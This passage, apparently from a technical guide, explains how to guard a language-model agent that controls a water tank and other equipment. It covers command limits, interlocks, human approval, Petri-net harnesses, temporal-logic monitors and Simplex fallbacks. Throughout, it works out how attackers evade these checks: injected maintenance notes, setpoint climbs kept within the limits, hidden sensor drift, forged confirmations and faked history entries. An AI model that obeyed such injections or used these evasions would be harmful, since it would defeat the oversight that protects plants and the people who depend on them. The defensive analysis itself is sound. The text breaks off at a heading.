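Besides giving the monitor a better water-level sensor, the owner can restrict what the agent may do with the pump, whatever the sensors report. Ordinary software between the agent and the PLC checks each command against fixed rules and refuses any that break them. The software never reads the maintenance notes or the agent's reasons, so the wording of an injection has no effect on it.

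### Limits on values and on how fast they change

In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends that owners reject setpoints outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and have a person approve safety-related changes, according to Help Net Security. Even a change to a safe value can cause an unplanned shutdown if it is too fast for the process.

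If the tank's owner allows only setpoints from 1.5 to 2.4 m and a total change of at most 0.1 m in any 10 minutes, the software rejects an injected order to hold 2.9 m. It also rejects the 2.7 m setpoint that the agent would choose after reading the false sensor-test record.

The software has to add up the changes over the whole 10 minutes. If it only compared each command with the previous one, an agent could send a 0.1 m change every second and go from 2.0 to 2.4 m within a few seconds. The checking layer in Joo and Kim's drying plant limited both the size of each step and the cumulative change. It refused commands nine times for exceeding the cumulative limit and once for too large a step.

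An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. For example, the attacker could use an injected note to request a setpoint of 2.1 m now, then 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 m at 10-minute intervals. Every command passes, and the setpoint reaches 2.4 m after half an hour. The water is then 0.6 m below the rim, so a pump at full speed would fill the tank in 200 seconds instead of 333.

The climb also shortens the slow sensor attack, in which the attacker hides just under 0.042 m of error an hour from the water balance. The higher the setpoint, the less error the attacker needs to bring the water to the float switch at 2.8 m:

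| Setpoint | Hidden error needed | Time to reach the float switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m (no injection) | 0.8 m | 19 hours |
| 2.4 m (highest allowed) | 0.4 m | 9.5 hours |
| 2.7 m (possible without the limit) | 0.1 m | 2.4 hours |

The attacker can run the climb and the drift at the same time, so the whole attack takes 9.5 hours. The limits slowed the attack, which would otherwise have taken 2.4 hours, but did not detect it. The command log shows four ordinary setpoint changes, and the level and flow readings agree within the monitor's tolerance.

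An owner who expects such a drift can set the top setpoint low enough to allow for it. If an operator measures the level by hand every eight hours, the attacker can hide at most 0.34 m of drift between measurements. With a top setpoint of 2.4 m, the true level then stays below 2.74 m, short of the float switch, but with one of 2.5 m it could reach 2.84 m.

Tight limits also block useful commands. In Joo and Kim's plant, the agents tried 11 times to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The layer blocked every attempt even though no attacker was present, so a blocked command alone is poor evidence of an injection.

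The rules must also be kept where the agent cannot change or skip them. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine whose control application enforces limits on a language-model agent. Some other rules, including a limit on how fast power may rise and a requirement that a person authorise a new material, are only project policy, so a misled agent could break them. Nobody has yet tested the enforced limits against deliberate attempts to get round them.

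### Commands that are safe only in some conditions

A rule such as "do not open the inlet when the tank is nearly full" requires an interlock, because a fixed range cannot express it. To apply an interlock, the checking software needs the current state of the equipment as well as the command.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether language models could check commands before they take effect. It used 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. On a mixing tank, for example, opening the inlet valve is safe at 50% full and unsafe at 96%, and switching on the heater is safe at 40 °C and unsafe at 92 °C. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

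Four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters judged the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command with both the rules and the state. Without the state, the two cases in a pair look identical, so no judge can reliably get both right. One model allowed everything and another refused everything, and neither got both cases right in any pair. The model that refused everything still got 66% of individual cases right because most of them were unsafe, so that percentage alone would mislead an owner into thinking it worked.

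With the state included, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 right. It was bound to, because the same rules defined the correct answers, but the result shows that the models failed at something ordinary software can do. Taukoor and colleagues did not run any commands on equipment, and the models are small by current standards.

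The program depends on accurate state values. If an attacker reports the mixing tank as half full when it is at 96%, the interlock will let the inlet valve open. A range limit on the setpoint would still work, because it does not use sensor readings.

Fixed checks of this kind already guard real equipment. *APEXA* (2026) describes a language-model agent at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, where five checks run in the server that controls the motors. The 50 test scenarios included positions out of range, moves of more than half a motor's travel, several motors moving without an interlock, and an injected order to ignore all limits. *APEXA* reports no failures in 200 tests of these checks. Fixed code gives the same answer every time, so this count matters less than whether the scenarios cover all the dangerous commands.

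When the effect of a command is hard to express as a rule, software can simulate the command before it runs. In *From Detection to Action*, a simulator runs the proposed commands from the present state, and a validator checks for broken interlocks, values outside the permitted envelope, and actuators moving too fast. If it finds any, the agent revises the plan. The safety system takes over if the agent doesn't produce a safe plan in time. For the tank, the simulation would start from the reported level, so a false reading would undermine it too.

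The strictness of a check can matter more than whether a check exists. *SiLR* (2026) tested gates for agents on two pools of actions that were all physically unsafe. The rule from an earlier power-grid system admitted 258 unsafe actions in one pool and 432 in the other, while *SiLR*'s full rule admitted none. The researchers built these pools deliberately, so the counts do not measure how often such actions would arise in use.

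*SiLR* also tested the agent against a fake operator order for an aggressive setpoint, false observations, and attempts to stall it. None of the 60 attacks succeeded, and none of the 15 runs without an attack failed. With only 60 attempts, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Approval by a person

Human approval is useful for commands that are sometimes right and sometimes dangerous. The tank's owner might treat 1.8 to 2.2 m as the normal range and require an operator's approval for anything else between 1.5 and 2.4 m. The climb caused by the injection would then stop at 2.2 m until an operator approved the next step.

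Software with fixed rules has to decide which commands need approval, because a misled agent could describe a dangerous change as routine. *NRT-Bench* (2026) uses such rules in a simulated control room, where language-model operators run a plant while an outsider sends them messages. Changing a safety-related system requires the third level of approval in normal operation and the fourth in an emergency. The rules deny any attempt to disable a safety system, no matter who approves it.

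Each approval should also cover only one command and expire when the agent uses it. An operator who clicks "always accept", as the user with the mock pump did, approves future commands without seeing them. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter between an agent and a laboratory's ion-trapping equipment that authorises each call separately. The filter is designed to work without the agent's cooperation, because the agent might write unsafe commands after reading hostile text in an experiment log. The system's software authorises each call once the operation has passed a simulation and a check of each device's limits.

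### Requiring steps in the right order

Some commands are safe only after other steps have been completed. At the tank, the owner might let the agent correct for a faulty sensor only after a second technician has confirmed the fault and an operator has approved the new setpoint. The agent could ignore a rule in its prompt that required this order. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use a Petri net to enforce such an order outside the model.

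A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions. A place holds a whole number of marks, each standing for a fact or a resource, such as one unused approval. A transition is an event or an action, such as changing the setpoint. For every place *p* and transition *t*, Pre(*p*, *t*) is the number of marks that *t* takes from *p*, and Post(*p*, *t*) is the number it puts there. If *M*(*p*) is the number of marks now in *p*, the transition is enabled only when, for every place:

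M(p) ≥ Pre(p, t)

When the transition happens, or fires, the new number of marks is:

M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t)

In the tank's net, a setpoint change takes one mark from "fault confirmed" and returns it, because the fault remains confirmed. It also takes one mark from "approved" but does not return it.

| Event | Marks in "fault confirmed" | Marks in "approved" | Setpoint change enabled? |
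|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | No |
| Second technician confirms the fault | 1 | 0 | No |
| Operator approves a new setpoint | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Agent changes the setpoint | 1 | 0 | No |

If the agent tries again, the software blocks the change because the approval has been used up. An ordinary "approved" flag would stay set, so the agent could reuse it. If the net starts with no approvals, the number of setpoint changes can never exceed the number of approvals, whatever order the agent acts in. Gu and Zhu also attach details to the marks, so an operator's approval of 2.2 m would not authorise 2.4 m.

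The software runs each proposal through four checks. The proposal must name a known action, its values must pass separate tests, such as staying within the tank's limits, the transition must be enabled, and a supervisor must permit it. The supervisor is a precomputed table that rules out any step after which later events could lead to a forbidden state even if the agent does nothing more.

In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent releases software, and nothing may go live during an emergency freeze. If a release goes live automatically once started, an emergency could begin partway through, when nobody can stop the release. The calculation showed that no safe supervisor could allow such a release to start. Adding a final "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse solved the problem. A plant owner could use the same calculation to find operations, such as an automatic bulk transfer between tanks,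 that need a point at which the supervisor can stop them.

### Testing the Petri net against injections

Gu and Zhu simulated injections against the release agent, using a script in place of the language model. The script normally proposed the correct next step, but with a set probability it proposed an immediate deployment, as if following an injected instruction. They varied this probability from 0 to 0.5 and ran 10,000 episodes at each value. The script also proposed an ordinary step too early 15% of the time, to represent mistakes not caused by an injection.

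The evaluation compared the Petri net against no protection and against a classifier that missed 10% or 30% of the injected proposals. Even with no injections, about 15% of unprotected episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes deployed too early by mistake. The classifier did not prevent these deployments, since it checked only for injections. At higher injection rates, it reduced unauthorised deployments but did not eliminate them.

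With the Petri net, no unauthorised deployments occurred at any injection rate, and every episode completed its task. The software rejected the injected proposals, along with about 1.5 harmless but premature ones per episode.

The zero result follows from the design, because deployment requires a mark that only an approval can create. The scripted reviewer always approved at the proper time, every test passed, and no emergency occurred. The script also continued after each refusal, whereas a language model might stop or keep repeating the refused request. The simulation shows what happens once an injection has taken control of the model, but not how often injections do so.

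When an agent repeats refused requests, a stricter supervisor can waste fewer calls to the model than an equally safe but more permissive one. Suppose the release agent may run its tests and its security scan in either order, and an injection triggers premature deployment requests only while the tests are finished and the scan is not. If the agent makes such a request 90% of the time in that state, a supervisor that allows either order causes an average of 4.4 extra refusals per run. A supervisor that requires the scan first causes an average of 1.2, because the agent never enters that state.

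### When the record of a step is false

A Petri net enforces the order of the steps in its own record, which may differ from what happened in the plant. If the tank's net takes its "fault confirmed" mark from the maintenance notes, the contractor who filed the false test record could also file a false confirmation under a colleague's name. The net would then mark the fault as confirmed although nobody had confirmed it. The operator, who sees the same two notes, might approve the change, and the agent could then raise the setpoint as far as the value limits allow.

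Gu and Zhu prove that safety in the net carries over to the real system only under four assumptions, and they give an example of how each can fail:

- **The record is correct at the start.** It might already contain an approval that no person gave.
- **Each action in the net matches the real one.** The software might record a command to delete a live database as a command to delete a test copy.
- **The list of forbidden states is complete.** The designers might have left out leaked passwords.
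- **Nothing bypasses the net.** The agent might reach the equipment another way, or an emergency might happen without anyone telling the net.

The owner can block the agent's other routes to the equipment by keeping the equipment's passwords from the agent. False and missing events are harder to prevent. Gu and Zhu recommend that approvals take effect only through an authenticated interface, and that the software query the source of an emergency signal for its status before allowing a step that depends on it. The software stops accepting actions and calls a person if an event arrives that does not fit the record, but not if an event fails to arrive.

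At the tank, the second technician could confirm the fault through a separate login that no contractor holds. This would prevent the forged confirmation, but the technician could still repeat what the contractor told them. The separately wired pressure gauge is better evidence, because the software can compare its reading with the level sensor's before creating the mark.

### Noticing that the AI has left its task

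A command can obey every limit and still have nothing to do with the task the operator assigned. An operator who asks the tank's agent for a routine check has not asked for a new setpoint, so a monitor that knows the assigned task could block even a change to 2.1 m.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, used a driving simulator to measure how much such a monitor adds. Each vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and arrive before its fuel allowance ran out. They inserted faulty high-level commands that did not necessarily cause a collision, such as one to skip a checkpoint, and ran 108 faulty trips with each monitor.

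| Monitor | Trips in which it detected the faulty mission | Successful missions | Average switches to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts the rest of the mission | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The driving-safety monitor checked for collisions, not missed checkpoints. The monitor that checked the mission's current state detected many faults but often intervened too late to save the mission. Predicting each command's effect on the rest of the mission worked best, although 27% of missions still failed.

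The commands were random faults, so the 59% does not show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who had studied its predictions. The monitor also depends on a clear definition of the mission. Checkpoints and fuel are easy to list, but an instruction to "keep the tank running well" gives a monitor little to check.

### Sequences of tool calls and rules about time

An attacker can also spread a harmful action over several calls that each look normal. A monitor can detect this by learning which sequences are usual. Gu and Zhu mention ProbGuard, which models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain by learning how likely each state is to follow the current one. At the tank, such a monitor might flag a setpoint change as unusual if it came straight after the agent read a contractor's note. If the monitor is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, that text can mislead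 it too.

Another way is to write rules about the order and timing of events in temporal logic. A rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval looks like this:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every moment", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier time". A monitoring program reads the log of tool calls and reports any event that breaks the rule. The rule could also require a setpoint's approval to be less than 10 minutes old.

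*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five such rules to recorded runs of software agents. The rules covered destructive actions, disabling protection, payments, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring devices. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from harmless-looking steps. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At that rate, if the tank's agent did 20 routine jobs a day, about six would trigger false alarms.

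Most of the false alarms occurred because the recorded AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user gives only one instruction, at the start, so every payment or deletion broke the rule, and the monitor did no better than a list of risky actions would have. Kekatos and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the general rules to select runs for a person to review.

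The monitor flagged 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks before the final harmful call and another 17.7% only at that call. A monitor that can block calls could act on either warning, but if it can only alert an operator, a warning at the final call would usually come too late. In STAC, only 11.8% of attacks triggered an early warning.

More specific rules gave fewer false alarms. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads an email, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier in the transaction history, while in the attack it goes to an account that appears only in the email. A rule that flagged only payments to accounts missing from the transaction history lowered the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

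This rule relies on a history the attacker can write to. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted to look like a record of the attacker's account or address. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known contact in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. They fixed this by trusting a name only if a lookup by the agent had returned it, which cut both figures to zero without reducing detection.

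The fix would not expose the tank's false sensor-test record, because the agent queries the maintenance system for its notes and the system returns the contractor's record as a genuine answer. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their fix does not cover an attacker who controls the queried source. They also worked only from recordings, so their results do not show what an agent would do next if the monitor blocked it.

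For physical equipment, rules with time limits were demonstrated on short logs written for the purpose. One rule flagged the third operation of a device within six hours but allowed the same operations when they were further apart. Another accepted an authorisation six hours old and rejected one 40 hours old. These logs show that the monitor can apply such rules, but they do not provide a detection rate.

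At the tank, the first of these rules would catch the injected setpoint increases at the third one, 20 minutes after the first. An attacker who knew the rule could make two increases, wait until six hours after the first, and then make the other two. The setpoint would then reach 2.4 m in a little over six hours instead of half an hour. The combined attack would still take 9.5 hours, because the sensor drift takes that long anyway.

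## Switching to a fallback in time

Refusing a bad command does not stop what the equipment is already doing. If false readings have the tank's pump running at full speed, the water keeps rising until something else takes control of the pump. The fallback has to take over early enough for the pump to stop before the tank overflows.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor selects either the untrusted controller or the verified fallback at each step. The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback.

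In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) credit the Simplex architecture to their co-author Lui Sha, citing his 2001 article. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Zheng and colleagues now apply it to vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Such a model can propose any action, but it keeps control only while the conditions that make its actions acceptable hold.

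### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The safe set contains the states in which no harm occurs. For overflow of the tank, these are the levels below 3.0 m. The recoverable set is smaller because it contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The trigger is the condition that makes the monitor switch to the fallback, and it must occur while the system is still in the recoverable set.

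Suppose that switching to the fallback takes 10 seconds and the pump needs another 30 to stop. To be cautious, assume that the pump delivers its full flow until then. A monitor that waited until the water reached 3.0 m would spill 0.03 m³ a second for 40 seconds, or 1.2 m³ in total. To avoid a spill, it must switch at or below this level:

highest trigger level = 3.0 m − rate of rise × delay

At the usual demand, the water rises 0.003 m a second and the result is 2.88 m. If customers stop drawing water, it rises 0.005 m a second and the result is 2.80 m. The monitor can't predict demand, so the owner should use the lower figure. Pump speed also matters, because a tank at 2.9 m is recoverable with the pump off but not with it at full speed.

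For more complicated equipment, designers have to estimate the recoverable set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. They simulated the fallback about 1.19 million times from different positions and angles to find its region of attraction, the states from which it reliably brings the robot back to the path. Within that region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m. The robot can move 0.05 m between checks, so they set the trigger at 0.631 m.

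In a more realistic simulator, a robot with a poorly trained controller strayed up to 2.753 m from the path without the monitor and fallback, and up to 0.936 m with them. With them, the robot stayed within its limit, but it went further than 0.681 m because the test track had sharp turns that the earlier simulations had not covered.

A trigger that allows for only one control step can fail badly on real equipment. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested another robot with the same 1 m limit, introducing faults into its main controller at random times. The monitor predicted where the robot would be a moment later and switched to a fallback if none could recover it from there.

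| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m. The real robot behaved differently from the model, which left out effects such as wheel slip and the motors' delay. The tank's owner should therefore measure how long the pump takes to stop instead of relying on the manufacturer's figure.

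### The tank's time budget

Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading while the pump is at full speed and the water is at 2.0 m. The running water balance raises an alarm at the second frozen reading.

| Step | Time | Rise in the water |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the attack | 20 s | 0.06 m |
| The fallback takes over | 10 s | 0.03 m |
| The pump stops | 30 s | 0.09 m |
| Total | 60 s | 0.18 m |

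The water stops at 2.18 m. Half of the delay comes from the pump, so a faster detector would help less than a valve that closed in five seconds.

If the attacker also falsifies the flow readings, the water balance raises no alarm, and the float switch has to stop the pump. The water reaches the switch at 2.8 m and rises for another 40 seconds, because the switch takes 10 seconds to act and the pump takes 30 seconds to stop. In that time the water rises 0.12 m, to 2.92 m, which is 0.08 m below the rim.

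That margin disappears if demand stops. The water then rises 0.20 m in the same 40 seconds and reaches exactly 3.0 m, so a small wave or one more second of delay would cause a spill. Lowering the float switch to 2.7 m would restore a 10 cm margin.

The starting level also matters. If the contractor's false test record has already raised the water to 2.7 m when demand stops, a 60-second response also ends at 3.0 m. A limit of 2.4 m on the agent's setpoint would keep the water at or below 2.7 m in the same attack. Command limits therefore give the fallback more time, even when they do not stop the attack.

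### What the fallback should do

The simplest fallback is to hold the last command, which works for a few seconds of missing data, when conditions have barely changed. But after an attack, the last command may be the attacker's. Holding the pump at full speed would fill the tank in 333 seconds. Holding the last setpoint would be safer if that setpoint was sound, but the PLC would still act on a false level reading.

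A fixed controller responds to changing conditions without using the AI. For the tank, this is the PLC with its stored setpoint of 2.0 m. Switching to it makes behaviour predictable but loses whatever the agent was adding, such as a higher reserve before a busy evening.

Handing over to an operator makes sense when the right action depends on something no sensor measures. The operator needs time to notice the alarm, find out what is true and act, which might be possible in 333 seconds but probably not in the 100 seconds it takes to fill the tank from 2.7 m. The handover also fails if the operator's screen shows the same false readings.

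Shutting down is the easiest fallback to verify, but few systems can stay off indefinitely.

| System | Suitable fallback | Problem with an immediate shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Fixed controller with an independent level reading, then stop the pump near the top | Customers empty the tank in about 17 minutes |
| Road vehicle | Limit the speed, then brake to a stop | A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind |
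| Aircraft | Simpler flight controller, then the pilot | The aircraft has to keep flying until it can land |
| Power grid | Local controllers at each power station | Customers lose power, and restarting can take hours |

The possible fallbacks that Zheng and colleagues list include aborting the mission, emergency braking, restricted speed and a safe hover, which is an option for a small drone but not for an airliner. On a power grid, operators can usually keep the last generation schedule for a few minutes while local controllers correct small imbalances. These controllers measure the grid's frequency at their own generators, so false data sent to the control centre does not directly affect them.

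### A fallback that reads the same false sensor

Switching from the agent to the PLC does not help if the level sensor is frozen at 1.5 m. The PLC reads the same sensor and runs the pump at full speed, so the water keeps rising even though the monitor detected the attack and switched controllers on time.

Bansal and colleagues prove a related result for driving software with a safety layer that checks for obstacles the vehicle's AI has missed. If the safety layer and the AI's obstacle detector both depend on the output of the same earlier function, a single fault in that function can cause errors in both, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. Their guarantee assumes that every sensor works, so it does not cover false sensor readings, but a shared sensor creates the same problem as a shared function.

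The tank's fallback should therefore control the pump using the separately wired pressure gauge. Without that gauge, the monitor could slow the pump to match demand if it still had accurate flow readings. If the whole plant network may be compromised, the owner can only stop the pump and send someone to measure the level.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two complete Simplex systems, each on a single small computer. Each used a hypervisor, which lets separate operating systems share a computer while keeping them isolated. The neural network ran on one side under Linux, and the monitor and fallback ran on the other side, which also controlled the motors. The network could only propose a command, so an attacker who took over its side could not drive the motors directly.

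In the first system, the neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The fallback was a simple formula that multiplied each error by a fixed number. The state *x* consisted of two angles and their rates of change. To decide when to switch, the monitor calculated an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

The matrix *P* defines an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can recover. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor calculated the index every 2 milliseconds and switched to the fallback when it reached 1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the neural network later resumed control.

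The monitor also switched to the fallback if the neural network failed to send a new command on time. The deadline was 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976. An attacker who slightly slowed the network's computer could therefore make it miss the deadline, but the fallback would keep the pendulum under control.

To guarantee safety, the monitor should have checked the predicted next state, because a single bad command could take the pendulum past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this check to save computing time. They considered the ellipsoid cautious enough, and leaving it out caused no failure in their experiments.

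The second system was a rover that drove along a 20 m corridor course with turns. It measured distances ten times a second with LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser pulses. The monitor divided the space near obstacles into three zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, the rover stopped until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

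To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the speeds that the neural network requested, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover began to weave between the walls. The zones repeatedly limited its speed, and it finished the course without a collision or a safety stop. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack.

The test also did not tamper with the sensors. The neural network, the monitor and the fallback all used the same LiDAR distances, just as all three parts of the pendulum system used the same two angle sensors. The separation protects the monitor from a compromised AI, but if an attacker made the LiDAR report a clear corridor, the monitor would never place the rover in a zone.

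### Sharing information between the AI and the safety layer

A cautious fallback can make a system almost useless. Perception Simplex, an earlier design, had a safety layer that used LiDAR and a fixed geometric method to find obstacles the car's AI had missed, and braked the car to a full stop if one looked dangerous. The geometric method is guaranteed to detect a tall enough obstacle at a given distance, which sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer had no information about lanes, so it also stopped the car for harmless objects beside the road.

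Bansal and colleagues added communication in both directions between the safety layer and the AI. In one direction, the safety layer reports the missed obstacle to the AI, which can then plan again. The safety layer accepts the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes if it doesn't. In the other direction, the safety layer receives the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores those further away.

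They tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. The AI received no warning of a stationary obstacle in or near its own lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
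| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the designs caused a collision when the obstacle was beside the lane. Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds to finish, compared with 10.5 seconds for the AI alone. Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the gain over Perception Simplex is large. The researchers tested replanning in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested both directions in one system.

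The lane information does carry a risk. The proof shows that the safety layer still protects against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is correct. If both are wrong, the chance of an unsafe plan is:

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Here *f₁* is the chance that a lane error spoils the plan directly, *f₂* is the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f₃* is the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If each is 50%, the result is 62.5%, compared with 50% for Perception Simplex and 75% for the AI alone.

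Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, so the new link does not weaken the original guarantee. This is reasonable for accidental faults, which seldom occur together. An attacker could cause both faults at once, for example by hiding an obstacle from the AI and painting false lane markings that make the obstacle seem to be in the next lane. The safety layer would then release the throttle when it should brake.

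### Forcing the system onto its fallback

Sometimes the attacker wants to trigger the fallback. Suppose each alarm keeps the tank on its fallback for 30 minutes. A single-sample test with a threshold of three standard deviations raises about 23 false alarms a day, which would put the tank on fallback for about 11.5 hours a day without any attack, or nearer nine hours if the alarms came at random and some overlapped. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce the time on fallback to about 16 minutes a day.

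An attacker can easily undo that improvement. One false reading every half hour (48 of the day's 8,640) would permanently prevent the agent from regaining control. Al-Eryani's results show that a monitor that acts on the worst possible state cannot prevent this.

The damage depends on the fallback. If the PLC holds the level at 2.0 m from an accurate gauge, the owner loses only the agent's adjustments. If the fallback stops the pump for 30 minutes, a single false reading is enough to empty the tank.

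Some attackers could force a fallback without falsifying anything. Anyone who can put a box in front of the rover can make it stop until a person releases it. Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten with an object beside the lane, so a person could immobilise a car using it by leaving something at the roadside. When testing a fallback, the owner should ask how long the system can run on it before causing harm, and assume that an attacker will try to keep the system in fallback longer than that.

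### Responding in stages

A monitor can limit the harm from false alarms by responding to weak evidence with a mild restriction and saving the full switch for strong evidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that growing uncertainty could first tighten the AI's operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to the fallback. The tank's stages might be:

| Evidence | Response | Typical false alarms |
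|---|---|---|
| Water balance off by 3 standard deviations | An operator must approve the agent's setpoint changes | About 23 a day |
| Water balance off by 5 standard deviations | The PLC returns to 2.0 m and reads the pressure gauge | About one every 200 days |
| Water reaches the float switch | The pump stops | Only if the switch fails |

The higher threshold for the full switch adds little delay in a fast attack. When the level reading is frozen and the pump runs at full speed, the balance passes five standard deviations at the third reading instead of the second. The response takes 70 seconds instead of 60, and the water rises 0.21 m instead of 0.18 m.

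The monitor can also adjust the AI's commands instead of taking control away. A safety filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep it safe. Jäger and colleagues warn that near the edge of the safe set, a filter can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the equipment. Another method blends the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. Blending gives smoother control but is harder to prove safe, because the commands can cancel out, as when one controller steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the vehicle drives straight into it.

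Fallbacks can also work in sequence. In their 2026 tests, Jäger and colleagues used a slower fallback that could recover from more positions, then switched to a faster one as the robot approached its path. In simulation, this let the main controller keep control slightly further from the path than either fallback did alone. On the real robot, with the monitor predicting half a second ahead, the pair broke the 1 m limit three times in 43 interventions. Used alone, each fallback stayed within the limit in all its interventions, 86 in total. Some violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback, so each extra fallback adds transitions that the owner has to test.

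### Recovering the true state

After a sensor attack, the monitor's own estimate of the level may be wrong because it includes false readings. The monitor has to discard everything since the attack began, which may be long before the alarm. This means going back 20 seconds for the frozen reading and possibly many hours for a slow drift, so the monitor needs to store old estimates and mark the ones that someone has checked independently.

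If the flow readings are still accurate, the monitor can then use the water balance to estimate the current level from the last trusted one. Suppose an operator measured 2.0 m by hand an hour ago, and since then 80 m³ has entered the tank and 78 m³ has left. The level should now be 2.2 m. After eight hours at the same rate, an inlet meter that reads 1% too high would make the estimate more than 0.6 m too high, which is too inaccurate to rely on. If the flow readings may be false too, the owner needs the pressure gauge or a new measurement by hand.

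The controller's memory may also need a reset. In a PID controller, the accumulated error grows for as long as the attack holds the reading at 1.5 m. When the true reading returns, the accumulated error could keep the pump running after the water has passed 2.0 m.

A compromised AI must also be restored. Nesti and colleagues note that their hypervisor can shut down the AI's side of the computer and restore it from a trusted backup, although they did not test this. For the tank's agent, the owner would restore the setpoint, remove the false note and start a new session. The hidden instruction remains in the old session's context, so the attacker could regain control if that session resumed.

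### Returning control to the AI

If the monitor used the same threshold to switch to the fallback and back, the system could flip rapidly between the AI and the fallback. Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues prevented this with two thresholds. The pendulum's monitor switched to the fallback at an index of 1 and returned control to the AI only when the index fell below 0.1.

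Another method is to wait for a fixed period, called the dwell time, before returning control. In 2025, Jäger and colleagues set this to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations. The wait and the cautious trigger slowed the robot. On the track with sharp turns, its average speed with the well-trained controller fell from 0.730 to 0.492 m/s. The 2026 design instead returns control once the robot is close enough to its path and heading. In three runs on an urban track, the fallback took over at the critical curve once per run on average, for about a second at most.

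These conditions show that the equipment is back in a good state, which is enough after a gust of wind or a software fault. After an attack, the tank level can be normal while the attacker still controls the sensor. Before the agent resumes control, the tank's owner should also require that the level sensor agree with the pressure gauge for a set period and that someone find the cause of the alarm. The agent could then start with a narrower setpoint range.

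If a person had to approve every return from fallback, an attacker could force a fallback with one false reading at night and keep the agent out until morning. Automatic returns would let the attacker try again every 30 minutes. The owner could allow two automatic returns a day and require a person's approval after that, provided the fallback can run the tank safely until someone arrives.

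## Testing the monitor and fallback against an attacker who knows them

Before the agent gets control of the tank, the owner needs evidence that the monitor and fallback can prevent an overflow when someone is trying to cause one. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's high benchmark score does not show that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. The test must therefore cover the sensors, agent, monitor, PLC and pump together, usually with the real controller connected to a simulated tank.

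### The test procedure

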